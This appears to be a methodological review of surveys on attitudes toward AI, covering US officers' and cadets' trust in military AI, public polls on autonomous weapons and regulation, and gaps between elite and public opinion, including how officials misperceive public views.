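Lushenko converted the five-point ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.11 equals a little under half a point on the original scale.

| Change in the technology | Effect on trust |
|---|---|
| Civilian casualties go from 0–2 to the highest level | −0.31 |
| Precision goes from moderate to maximum | +0.11 |
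| Control goes from shared with a human to fully autonomous | −0.09 |
| Regulation goes from none to international | +0.09 |
| Purpose goes from strikes to intelligence collection | +0.07 |
| Contribution to the mission goes from medium to high | +0.05 |

The effects of casualties, precision and autonomy are very unlikely to be due to chance. Some of the other effects are less certain because Lushenko counts a result as significant if chance would produce it less than one time in ten. The experiment compares roughly two dozen levels with a baseline, so two or three would pass that test even if none mattered. The preference for systems that protect troops over systems that carry out strikes only just passed.

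The casualty figures apparently ran from almost none to more than 1,000, while precision varied only from moderate to maximum. A narrower range of casualties would probably have produced a smaller effect, so the size of the casualties effect doesn't mean that officers care three times as much about civilians as about precision.

Officers trusted systems under shared control most and manually operated systems less. Full autonomy reduced trust by a further 0.12 when the system carried out strikes. In written comments, one officer wanted any strike system to be more than 95% accurate if no human could be held accountable for it. Another accepted civilian casualties as long as the system saved at least as many US soldiers.

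Neither the platform nor the identity of the other country using the technology made a detectable difference, even when that country was China or Russia.

Most of the averages Lushenko reports are between 0.58 and 0.70, on the trusting side of the scale, although he stresses the officers' scepticism. The exception was the average for systems with the most civilian casualties, 0.47. Officers who were sceptical of AI in general may have become more trusting once they read that a particular system was precise or well regulated.

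Two of the published conclusions go beyond what the experiment tested. The first, published by the Modern War Institute, is that officers trust AI more when its use aligns with international law. But the experiment varied who regulated the technology, not whether its use was lawful, and international rules did no better than American ones (0.67 against 0.66). Officers seem to have wanted the technology regulated but cared little about who regulated it.

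The second concerns the level of decision-making. The 2026 article presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions in the "war room", while the companion article applies the same data to the battlefield. The scenario describes a new army technology for purposes such as strikes and relaying communications, so an officer could rate it without thinking about AI that advises a president. Lushenko argues that similar considerations apply at every level of war, and invites anyone who doubts this to repeat the survey with explicitly strategic scenarios.

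### Supporting a system without trusting it

In the same month and at the same colleges, Lushenko ran a simpler experiment that did vary the level of decision-making, reported in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023). Four groups of officers read about AI used for either tactical or strategic decisions, under either human or machine oversight. A fifth group read a baseline version that specified neither. All five groups rated their trust in the technology and their support for it from one to five.

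Compared with the baseline, trust fell by 18.8% for strategic AI under machine oversight and by 10.5% under human oversight. Support for the machine-supervised version fell by 18.3%. Lushenko writes that officers show "more trust" in the human-supervised version, which is true only relative to the machine-supervised one.

Unexpectedly, support for tactical AI under machine oversight rose by about 6.5% over the baseline, more than for any other version, and officers supported it significantly more than they trusted it. This resembles the "trust paradox" that Kreps, George and Lushenko (2023) proposed for the American public in *Exploring the artificial intelligence “Trust paradox”*, in which people are more willing to use AI than to trust it.

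Lushenko suggests that officers may feel obliged to embrace a kind of warfare that goes against their own preferences. They could also want a system simply because it finds targets faster than the enemy can, even if they doubt that it will always work. Soldiers use plenty of other equipment that they expect to fail occasionally.

The gap between the trust and support ratings is also hard to interpret, because a three for trust and a three for support don't measure the same thing. The changes from the baseline are easier to interpret, since they compare answers to the same question. Whichever comparison is used, anyone studying officers should ask about support to learn whether they will adopt a system and about trust to learn how closely they will supervise it.

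Lushenko also found that officers trusted AI more if they believed that other countries' adoption of it compelled the United States to follow, and less if they had more education. These findings are correlations, because the research did not randomly assign officers' beliefs or education. In the conjoint, officers who favoured congressional approval of military AI trusted it more, which is also a correlation.

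### What war-college students can stand for

War-college students are mid-career officers, the group from which the services will choose their future generals and admirals. Most of those in the conjoint experiment were between 36 and 55. The results are therefore useful evidence about people who may decide in ten years which systems to buy and how to use them.

The findings are weaker evidence about people other than the respondents. Lushenko calls the respondents a convenience sample that represents neither the US military nor the Army or Navy. Today's generals have different experience, enlisted soldiers will operate many of the systems, and civilians make the final decisions on war. Students surveyed by a member of their college's faculty may also lean towards what the college teaches, such as the importance of human judgement.

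Random assignment makes the comparison between precise and imprecise systems fair for the officers who took part, but other officers could weigh precision differently. Lushenko found such a difference in a follow-up in November 2023, when nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains university students to become officers, completed the same experiment. They trusted AI more than the war-college officers did and were more willing to accept an inaccurate system, particularly if it contributed a lot to the mission.

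Results from other countries are patchier. Lushenko cites a study in which senior British officers relied on largely the same considerations as the Americans. *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence* draws on surveys of students on Finland's General Staff Officer Course in 2023 and 2025, who were asked how acceptable it is to use AI in military operations.

The American results may also be out of date, because the officers answered in October 2023, well before the US military used AI extensively to speed up targeting in its 2026 war against Iran. That experience could have raised or lowered their trust in AI.

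### Watching cadets take advice

People's stated trust in AI may differ from how they act on its advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measured this directly with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. In May 2025, the researchers emailed 529 cadets on a compulsory course, offering a tiny amount of course credit, and 45% responded.

The cadets looked at pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied who gave the advice, whether it was right, and whether its source had finished testing and training. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. All 702 were 25 or younger and had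 attended university.

In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and sex, the figures were about 8% and 18%. Like the war-college officers, cadets responded to evidence that a system works. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source of the advice had finished its testing, but whether that source was an AI or a human made little difference.

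The researchers tentatively attribute the difference to military education. But the cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, and the public sample may have tried less hard. In the practice rounds, the public identified 52% of the aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, while the cadets identified 77%. Someone who is guessing has little reason to stick to a first answer. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but those scores are only a rough measure of effort.

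Their second finding, that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, looks unreliable. The analysis was supposed to cover only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should have been about 524 rounds with AI advice of any kind. The published figure for cadets is based on 516 rounds, so it appears to include those in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, cadets who were right from the start and had no reason to switch were counted as distrusting the AI.

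### Surveys of international-relations scholars

Foreign-policy specialists outside government are easier to list than officers or officials because universities publish the names of their staff. The Teaching, Research and International Policy (TRIP) Project at William & Mary polls American international-relations scholars two or three times a year, according to TRIP's *Snap Poll Methodology*. For its May 2025 poll, it tried to contact every such scholar in the United States (Peterson, Powers and Tierney 2025, *Snap Poll 22 Report*), so its sampling frame should be close to complete.

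AI has not been prominent in these polls. *Snap Poll 19 Report* (Tierney 2024) lists the topics for July 2024 as trade, nuclear use, Ukraine, the US election and campus protests over Gaza. The introduction to the 2025 report mentions President Trump's first 100 days. TRIP could easily add a question on loss of control or autonomous weapons, and the answers would come from specialists in war and diplomacy who hadn't volunteered for a survey on AI.

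### Officers and the public

Of these studies, only the West Point one used the same questions for a military group and the public. Results on its attitude questions were mixed. The figures are net agreement (agree minus disagree).

| Statement about AI | Cadets | Young, educated public |
|---|---|---|
| It has many beneficial applications | +88 | +73 |
| It is exciting | +80 | +62 |
| It is sinister | −33 | +7 |
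| It is more accurate than humans | −7 | +27 |

Cadets were also more worried than the public about AI's dangers. They liked the technology more but had less faith in its accuracy. Timing could explain some of this difference, because the public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI chatbots had become familiar and their mistakes well known.

Lushenko's conjoint experiment allows a looser comparison between officers and the public, because he took its levels of precision and autonomy from earlier research on the American public. By his account, Kreps and colleagues found that greater accuracy and less machine control raised public support, as they raised officers' trust. Regulation affected officers' trust but not public support. Officers may have paid more attention to it because they would have to work under the rules and could be blamed if something went wrong.

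The most detailed recent public survey asks a different question. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries between January and March 2026. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 to 7. These are the American averages:

| Use of AI | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.22 |
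| Recommending safe evacuation routes | 5.15 |
| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.99 |
| Identifying targets for future air strikes | 4.85 |
| Suggesting attack options during combat | 4.83 |
| Destroying enemy units without human intervention | 4.31 |

Americans therefore rated AI lower when it could kill without a human involved, as the officers did. Their ratings fell by 0.52 points between AI that suggests attacks and AI that carries them out. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is about 0.09, the same as the average effect of full autonomy in the war-college conjoint. The match is partly luck, because one scale measures appropriateness and the other trust. The public survey was also not an experiment, so its items differ in more than autonomy. The last item, for instance, describes a defence system, which may have made it more acceptable.

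Even that last use scored above 4, the middle of the scale, in every country except Britain, where it averaged 3.89. Yet Americans also gave an average of 6.05 out of 7 to the statement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. A pollster could cite the first result to report that Americans accept autonomous weapons, or the second to report that they reject them. The averages exclude people who felt unable to judge, who made up about 22% of Americans for the autonomous system.

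Belief that AI benefits society was the best predictor of support across the nine countries, followed by hawkish views on military force. People who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive, though Jungherr and colleagues had expected them to be less so. One possible reason is that people who consider AI powerful don't want their own country to go without it.

A Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025 fits that explanation. In *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, Vigers and Lall report that 39% supported US development of autonomous weapons and 48% opposed it. When asked to suppose that other countries had developed such weapons first, 53% supported US development and 32% opposed it. Strong support rose 13 points to 25%, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*.

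This doesn't necessarily contradict the war-college conjoint, in which it made no difference whether China or Russia had the technology. In every version the officers read, some other country had adopted it, so the experiment didn't test the effect of having a foreign competitor. The officers also rated trust, whereas Gallup measured whether people wanted the weapons. A rival's weapon gives people a reason to want their own, even though it gives them no reason to think theirs will work better. To find out whether officers react as the public does, a researcher could ask them Gallup's two questions word for word.

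Public support for a ban looks much stronger when the ban would apply to everyone. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 74% of Americans wanted the United States to work towards a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. Support was 75% among Republicans and 77% among Democrats. Overall support had been 81% in 2024. The programme, at the University of Maryland, surveyed 1,202 adults from opt-in online panels in July and August 2025.

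Unlike Gallup's respondents, these respondents first read a briefing and arguments from both sides, so the result reflects their views after a short introduction to the subject. Majorities of 60% to 64% found the arguments against a treaty convincing, and 74% to 81% found those in favour convincing.

The two polls are compatible. If both described the same population accurately, at least 27% of Americans (74 + 53 − 100) would want a treaty and would also want the United States to build the weapons if others did so first. Neither figure can be compared directly with the 56% in the national-security survey, whose respondents were not briefed beforehand or asked about an enforcement agency. The 18-point difference from the Maryland result therefore does not measure the gap between specialists and the public.

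## Comparing elite and public opinion on AI

In May 2023, 45% of the British MPs in YouGov's survey for Appraise agreed that AI was developing too fast. In February 2026, 63% of American adults said it was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*. The 18-point difference could reflect an **elite-public gap**, meaning a difference in how an elite group and the general public answer the same question, but it could just as easily come from nationality, question wording or nearly three years of news about AI.

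### What a fair comparison needs

Comparing elite and public opinion requires both groups to answer the same question with the same answer options. The MPs agreed or disagreed with a statement, while Pew's respondents chose between "too quickly", "too slowly", "about the right pace" and "not sure".

The two surveys also have to take place at about the same time, though this matters more for some subjects than others. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans the same questions in February–March and June–July 2026. Opposition to new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61%, so officials surveyed in March and voters surveyed in July might seem to disagree only because of the date. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65% to 68%, a change that could be due to chance.

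The Pew Research Center reports that the share of Americans with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose only from 62% to 67% between 2024 and 2026, but opinion within each party changed more. The share fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. A comparison of Republican legislators with Republican voters would therefore give a very different result depending on the year of the poll.

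Finally, readers need to know whom each sample represents and how large it is. The sampling error of a gap between elite and public opinion combines the errors of both surveys. Annenberg's summer survey has a margin of error of 3.5 points, and a random sample of 100 officials from a large group has a margin of about 9.8 points. The margin for the gap between them is √(3.5² + 9.8²), or about 10.4 points. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the small sample of officials, so surveying more of the public would barely reduce it.

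### Separating composition from position

Officials differ from the public in sex, age, education and other traits, some of which are correlated with views on AI. The **composition effect** is the part of a gap between officials' and the public's opinions that arises from these differences.

Suppose that 60% of men and 75% of women in the general public support a rule on AI, and that 49% of the public are men. Overall support is then:

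0.49 × 60 + 0.51 × 75 = 67.7%

Among officials, 58% support the rule, so the gap is 9.7 points. But 72% of the officials are men. If male officials thought like other men and female officials like other women, support among officials would be:

0.72 × 60 + 0.28 × 75 = 64.2%

The composition effect is the difference between 67.7% and 64.2%, about 3.5 points. The other 6.2 points separate officials from members of the public of the same sex. Some of this gap may come from what officials learn, whom they meet and what they are responsible for in their jobs, and some may come from age, education or wealth, which the calculation leaves out.

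The answer also depends on whether the analyst uses the difference in support between men and women in the public or among officials. The composition effect above multiplies the 23-point difference in the share of men by the public's 15-point difference in support. If 55% of male officials and 66% of female officials support the rule, total support among officials is still 58%, but the difference between the sexes is only 11 points. Using that figure, composition explains 2.5 points of the gap. Both calculations are legitimate, so a careful analyst reports both or explains the choice.

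Reweighting the public sample to resemble the officials is easier than the reverse, because a public sample of 1,300 contains many older men with degrees, while a sample of 100 legislators may contain only two or three women under 40.

A gap in support for a rule is real even if it comes from composition, for example because most legislators are men. The calculation helps predict whether the gap would shrink if voters elected a different mix of people.

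### Kertzer's reassessment and the replies

In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Joshua Kertzer argued that political scientists overstate how differently elites and the public make decisions, and that many differences in their attitudes come from who makes up each group rather than from elites' expertise.

The evidence on attitudes comes from 12 rounds of American surveys between 1975 and 2018, in which 5,741 foreign-policy leaders and 20,479 members of the public answered matching questions. Kertzer calculated the correlation (1 is a perfect match) between the two groups' answers across questions. It ranged from 0.38 to 0.80 depending on the year, and from 0.76 to 0.90 after he adjusted for demographic traits.

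To compare how the two groups make decisions, he collected 26 studies in which researchers had run the same experiment on elites and on ordinary people. The studies provided 162 comparisons of how much a change in the question affected each group's answers. The difference between the groups was statistically significant in 39 comparisons, or 19 (12%) after correcting for the number of tests.

The most detailed reply is Guntermann and Lenz's *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer* (2022). They removed 23 comparisons that they thought didn't belong, such as placebos, and merged similar ones from the same study. This raised the share of comparisons with a significant difference from 12% to 23%, which they still regard as broadly consistent with the original result.

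Their more serious objection is that most of the experiments had little effect on either group. Only 28 treatments had a significant effect on the public and 30 on elites. If neither group reacts to a change in wording, their reactions will look the same, but that is little evidence of how either group makes decisions. The groups differed significantly in 43% of the comparisons where the public reacted and in 63% of those where elites reacted.

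The objection is good, but those two percentages probably exaggerate the differences. Effects that reach significance in a small sample are often overestimates, so selecting them tends to select large gaps too. It is also unclear how rare successful treatments were. The replication's text compares the 28 and the 30 with totals of 139 or 162 treatments, but its charts appear to count them after treatments were merged, which left only 90. If so, about a third of the treatments worked.

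Guntermann and Lenz support Kertzer on attitudes. They compared the answers of elites and ordinary people who had received no experimental treatment, on subjects that went beyond foreign policy, and found a correlation of 0.87 without adjusting for demographics.

A high correlation between officials' and the public's support shows that the two groups rank issues in a similar order, but not how far apart they are on a given AI bill. If officials' support were exactly 15 points below the public's on every question, the correlation would still be 1.

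*Are the elites worse than you think?*, a 2020 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, took an early version of Kertzer's paper to mean that elites argue from their class and demographic biases rather than their expertise. This goes too far, because a diplomat may have better reasons for an opinion than a demographically similar dentist who shares it. Comparing elite and public opinion also can't show which group is right.

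Kertzer's attitude data end in 2018 and concern foreign policy, where elites and voters have had decades to hear each other's arguments. Only surveys about AI can show whether the composition of the two groups matters as much for opinion on AI.

### High-status respondents in seven countries

The largest such survey defines "elite" loosely. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 adults from online panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. It classes the 1,632 respondents with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job as elite. These respondents are not office-holders, and most of them probably have no more influence over AI policy than other members of the public.

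In the survey's conjoint experiment, each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing or in warfare. Each proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to promote technological innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally.

Across the whole sample, aiming at safety made a proposal 12.5 percentage points more likely to be chosen. Coming from a government and applying internationally each added about three points. Elites also favoured safety, but its effect was 8.5 points smaller among them than among non-elites, while the effect of government authority was 8.6 points larger. The effect of international rules did not differ significantly between the two groups.

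These differences are larger than the gaps between elites and the public as a whole, because the non-elite group includes only the 6,446 people with none of the three markers of status and leaves out the 6,161 people in between. Lundgren and Tallberg also label the analysis exploratory, because they had not planned it in advance.

The mix of countries is a bigger problem. The table gives the share of each national sample with high education and high income, and the effect, in percentage points, of each feature on the chance that respondents chose a proposal.

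| Country | High education | High income | Effect of safety | Effect of government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 58% | 48% | +3.0 | +1.6 |
| China | 46% | 35% | +1.3 | +10.5 |
| Brazil | 33% | 28% | +9.3 | −2.6 |
| South Africa | 22% | 25% | +14.2 | −3.0 |
| United States | 41% | 13% | +16.8 | +2.8 |
| Britain | 43% | 14% | +22.2 | +5.2 |
| Germany | 25% | 13% | +21.0 | +5.7 |

India and China have the most respondents with high education and income, and the weakest preference for safety. The elite group may therefore care less about safety simply because it contains more Indian and Chinese respondents. The published description of the comparison mentions no adjustment for country.

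By a rough calculation, the mix of countries alone could account for nearly seven points of the study's 8.5-point gap between elites and non-elites. The calculation assumes that the share of people with both high education and high income in each country is the product of the two columns, and it ignores occupation and survey weights. India and China would then supply about 60% of elite respondents but only 17% of non-elites. Even if status made no difference within any country, the effect of safety would be 7.6 points among elites and 14.3 among non-elites.

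The same calculation for government authority accounts for less than one point of the 8.6-point gap. So the finding that high-status people prefer government rules to company rules looks fairly solid, while the finding that they care less about safety could be mostly a composition effect. Repeating the analysis within each country would show whether it is.

### AI experts as a third group

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) is the best-designed comparison of specialist and public opinion on AI. It compares answers to the same questions from 5,410 American adults, surveyed in August 2024, and 1,013 AI experts, surveyed between August and October. The public sample came from Pew's randomly recruited panel. The researchers found the experts by listing authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences and looking up their email addresses.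 Nobody knows the true makeup of the AI profession, so the experts' answers are unweighted and describe only those who replied.

| Opinion | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the US over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm me | 76% | 24% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 39% | 64% |
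| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| More worried that regulation will be too weak than too strict | 56% | About 60% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

Experts were much more hopeful than the public about AI in general and less worried about jobs, but about as worried about misinformation, bias and weak regulation. However, 62% of experts expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public.

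Some of the gap in the table comes from uncertainty rather than disagreement. A third of the public didn't know whether AI would benefit or harm them, compared with 9% of experts. Among people who gave an opinion, 84% of experts and 36% of the public expected a benefit, a gap of 48 points instead of 52.

The sex ratio of the AI profession clearly isn't the main reason for its optimism. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women thought AI would be good for the country, compared with 22% of men and 12% of women in the public. The experts' overall figure was 56%, which implies that about 74% of them were men. Reweighting the public to be 74% male would raise its figure by only about 2.5 points. The sex ratio explains about seven points if the calculation instead uses the much wider difference between male and female experts. Either way, more than 30 points of the 39-point gap between experts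 and the public remain. Education, age and income could account for some of that.

A smaller international study, *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026), covers subjects that Pew left out. It compared 76 AI practitioners with 212 members of the public who were surveyed in 2025. Of the practitioners, 31% thought companies should be allowed to train AI on public data without the explicit consent of copyright holders, while 64% disagreed. Among the public, the figures were 4% and 90%. The study also found that 74% of the public were strongly convinced that AI can't be creative, compared with 32% of practitioners.

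Loakman and Lin recruited volunteers through university mailing lists, social media, industry contacts and a website where people exchange survey answers. They criticise Pew for using a survey panel, which they say creates a substantial response bias. But Pew invited its panel members from a random sample of home addresses, and people who answer a link on Reddit are probably much less typical. The 27-point gap on copyright is hard to dismiss altogether, but the exact percentages mean little outside the sample.

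Neither study measures the views of policymakers. AI researchers know how the systems work, but they don't have to find votes for a bill, answer to constituents or fund an inspectorate. Most officials have those responsibilities but lack the technical knowledge. Pew received too few answers from experts working in government to report them separately. Technical experts are therefore a third group, distinct from the public and policymakers, and their optimism is not evidence that officials are optimistic too.

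### Officials and the public on regulation and risk

No one seems to have asked American or British officials and the public the same survey question about AI at the same time. Each available comparison uses different questions, surveys from different times, or other groups of respondents.

The elite and public surveys closest in time are Penta Group's survey of policymakers, staff and opinion formers, which ran from February to April 2026, and Annenberg's spring survey. Penta found that 51% of respondents put AI among the three areas most in need of more federal regulation, while 65% of the public told Annenberg that the government had done too little to regulate AI. The 14-point difference doesn't measure a gap between elite and public opinion, because a policymaker who wanted much stricter AI rules could still have ranked three other areas higher.

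Surveys of elites and the public asked somewhat more similar questions about which level of government should regulate AI. In the Capitol Pulse poll of congressional aides, 37% wanted only federal rules, 3% wanted only state rules and 57% wanted a mixture. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked the public which level should take the lead, and 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states and 33% weren't sure. Both groups favored the federal government over the states. The Annenberg question didn't offer a mixed option, so some people who wanted one may have answered "not sure".

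Aides may support government control of AI more strongly than the public does. On the most cautious reading, 77% of the aides preferred government to private industry as the regulator. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, the American public barely distinguished between rules from governments and rules from technology firms. This difference between aides and the public fits the experiment's finding about high-status respondents. But the aides answered a single direct question, while the public compared whole proposals. Also, 43% of the American respondents failed an attention check, and careless answers make any preference look weaker.

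The survey by Hatz and colleagues, conducted in waves in 2022 and 2023, provides the fullest figures on officials' views of AI risk. The public figures in the table come from Pew's 2024 and 2026 surveys and Annenberg's summer 2026 survey.

| Subject | Local officials | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Overall effect of AI | 55% negative for the US, up to 2100 (2023) | 40% negative for society, over 20 years (2026) |
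| Jobs | 48% expect fewer local jobs (2022–23) | 64% expect fewer jobs in the US (2024) |
| Data security | 64% expect it to weaken (2022–23) | 71% expect their own information to be less secure (2026) |
| False information | 69% expect more misinformation (2022–23) | 51% expect harm to the accuracy of online news (2026) |

Officials look less worried than the public about jobs, similarly worried about data, and more worried about misinformation and AI's overall effect. Question wording and survey year differ within every row, so only a consistent pattern across rows would be strong evidence of a general difference, and the table doesn't show one. In the first row, 31% of the public chose "equally positive and negative". Officials weren't offered that answer, and their figure would have been lower if many of them had chosen it. Still, the table is evidence against the idea that American officials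 are generally relaxed about AI while voters are alarmed.

The closest match between surveys of British MPs and the British public is on whether to put safety or innovation first. Of the MPs surveyed in May 2023, 60% put safety first and 14% put innovation and growth first, so about 80% of those who chose between them chose safety. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment in December 2025, the British public had the strongest preference for safety among the publics of seven countries. A safety objective raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by 22 points in Britain. Because the two proposals in a pair had the same objective about 43% of the time, this means that British respondents chose safety in roughly 70% of the pairs where the objectives differed. There is no sign here that MPs care less about safety than voters do, but the surveys were two and a half years apart, and more than half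 of MPs have been replaced since the first one.

TIME reported in a headline that the British public wants stricter AI rules than its government does. This compares voters' opinions with government policy. Ministers decide which bills get parliamentary time, so MPs could agree with the voters and still not have changed the policy. The comparison is worthwhile, but it can't show what legislators believe.

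The evidence for comparing views on catastrophe is even weaker. The Annenberg surveys include no question on extinction or loss of control, and neither was among the concerns in Pew's comparison with experts. The closest benchmark is the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of college graduates, whose median estimate for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 2% when given as a percentage but 1 in 30 million when given as odds. Most of the national-security professionals, choosing from ranges, put it below 1% over 50 years, so the answer format could determine which group looks more worried.

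### Testing the explanations

Some people explain gaps between elite and public opinion by arguing that those who understand AI fear it less. This fits the experts' hopes for AI but not their views on regulation, which were close to the public's. In the seven-country survey, people who correctly answered three factual questions about AI cared about safety roughly as much as everyone else and supported regulation slightly more.

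Frequent AI users are slightly less likely than the public as a whole to want more regulation of AI. In spring 2026, 60% of Americans who used AI many times a month or almost every day said the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 65% of all adults, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center. Policymakers use AI much more than the public does, but even if they were all heavy users and thought like other heavy users, this would lower their support for more regulation by only about five points.

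There is better evidence for economic interest, at least among experts. In *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) report that 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those working at companies. The two groups had similar confidence in the government. People who depend on an industry may come to trust it, though people who already trust it are also more likely to take a job there. The same two explanations apply to the results on copyright. Officials' salaries don't depend on AI, so any economic interest would have to come from donations, investments, jobs in their district or plans for a later career. Surveys of officials rarely cover these.

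**Party** divides Americans on regulation but explains little of the difference between most elites and the public. In summer 2026, 80% of Democrats, 58% of Republicans and 61% of independents in Annenberg's survey said that the government had done too little. Among the local officials whom Hatz and colleagues surveyed, 57% were Republicans and 36% were Democrats. Reweighting the public to that mix, and treating the rest as independents, gives:

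0.57 × 58 + 0.36 × 80 + 0.07 × 61 = 66%

That is only two points below the 68% for all adults. Party would matter much more in a survey of the Trump administration's appointees. If they were all Republicans and thought like Republican voters, party alone would produce a ten-point gap.

Contact with industry is a popular explanation that hardly anyone has tested. Companies may persuade the officials they meet, but they may also seek out officials who already agree with them. A single survey can't distinguish between these possibilities. A pollster could survey the same officials twice and ask, the second time, how many AI companies they had met in between. This could at least show whether opinions changed after the meetings.

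The last explanation is **responsibility for trade-offs**. An official has to think about who will enforce a rule, what it will cost and which other bill it will displace, while a voter can support it without dealing with any of these problems. A pollster could test this explanation with a paired experiment like those Kertzer collected, asking officials and the public about the same rule and mentioning its cost to a random half of each group. Suppose that mentioning the cost lowers support from 70% to 58% among the public but only from 60% to 57% among officials. That would indicate that officials had already allowed for the cost, and that most of the original ten-point gap came from the public not having thought about it. With 100 legislators, each half would have a margin of error of about 14 points, too wide to detect such a result. CivicPulse's samples of about 500 local officials would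 be more suitable, although the margin for each half would still be about six points.

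## Measuring what officials believe the public wants

An official's **perception error** is the difference between what the official thinks the public believes and what it does believe. An official can disagree with the public without making this error. Suppose 70% of a senator's constituents want companies to test powerful AI systems before release, and the senator opposes a law requiring it. If the senator estimates support at 70%, they disagree with their constituents but have no perception error. If they estimate it at 40%, they also have a perception error of 30 points. Another senator might favour the law but keep quiet because they wrongly think it is unpopular. A survey that only compared officials' opinions with the public's would not detect this mistake, even though it could decide a vote.

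### How researchers measure the error

Researchers ask each official what percentage of people in the district would agree with a statement. They then estimate the true percentage and subtract it from the official's guess.

Estimating the true percentage is harder because few districts have their own polls. A national survey of 56,200 people has only about 130 respondents per congressional district, and far fewer per state legislative district. Researchers therefore often use **multilevel regression and poststratification**. They use the whole survey to model how opinion varies with age, race, education, sex and place, so the estimate for a district with few respondents also draws on answers from similar people elsewhere. They then predict support among each type of person in each district and average those predictions, weighted by how many such people the census counts there.

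The resulting estimate has an error of its own, which carries over into the result:

measured error = (guess − true support) − (estimate − true support)

If the errors in the district estimates are random, they largely cancel out across hundreds of districts, so the average gap between officials' guesses and the estimates still shows whether officials tend to guess too high or too low. But the errors make individual officials look less accurate than they are. If every official were exactly right and the estimates had random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points, the typical official would still appear to be off by about 4 points.

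Errors that affect every district in the same direction don't cancel out. If people tell pollsters they support a rule but would vote against it after a hard-fought campaign, an official who is thinking of the vote will seem to underestimate support. Comparing several polls won't reveal this problem if they all share it.

### Candidates for state legislatures

Broockman and Skovron (2017), in *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites*, surveyed about 1,800 American state legislative candidates in October 2014, with a response rate of 21%. To keep staff from answering, they preferred home and personal addresses and began with a question that screened out anyone who wasn't a candidate. The table shows average support across the candidates' districts and the candidates' average guess of that support.

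| Policy | Actual support | Average guess | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84% | 48% | −36 |
| Ban on assault rifles | 57% | 39% | −18 |
| Abortion always legal | 55% | 46% | −9 |
| Legal status for some undocumented immigrants | 46% | 37% | −9 |
| Same-sex marriage | 57% | 50% | −7 |
| Religious exemptions from covering birth control | 44% | 47% | +4 |
| Police may question suspected undocumented immigrants | 38% | 50% | +12 |

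Every error is in the conservative direction. Some of this could come from candidates who didn't know and guessed near 50%, which lowers estimates for popular policies and raises them for unpopular ones. That could explain the errors in the last three rows and most of the error on background checks. It can't explain why the average guess on assault rifles was well below 50%, or why the guess on legal status was further from 50% than the true figure.

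Candidates knew roughly how their districts compared with others. Their guesses rose steadily with actual support but were too conservative at almost every level. Republicans made larger errors than Democrats, though Democrats also overestimated how conservative their districts were. The pattern was the same among incumbents, eventual winners and candidates in close races.

Broockman and Skovron suggest that the bias arises because politicians hear more from conservatives. In a 2008 survey, Republican citizens were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their House member's office to express an opinion. This explanation implies that the bias could shrink or reverse if liberals became more active. Broockman and Skovron found no similar bias in data from earlier decades.

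### Congressional aides and interest groups

*Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) reports a survey that asked chiefs of staff and legislative directors similar questions in August 2016. The survey received 101 responses from 91 offices, a response rate of 9.6%. Democratic offices supplied 54% of the respondents but employed only 43% of all senior aides.

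Of the aides who answered, 91% underestimated their constituents' support for background checks on gun sales, and 78% underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide. The researchers checked whether errors in the estimates of district opinion could explain the carbon result. Earlier work had found that such estimates fell within 7 points of independent local polls, but 72% of aides were off by more than that.

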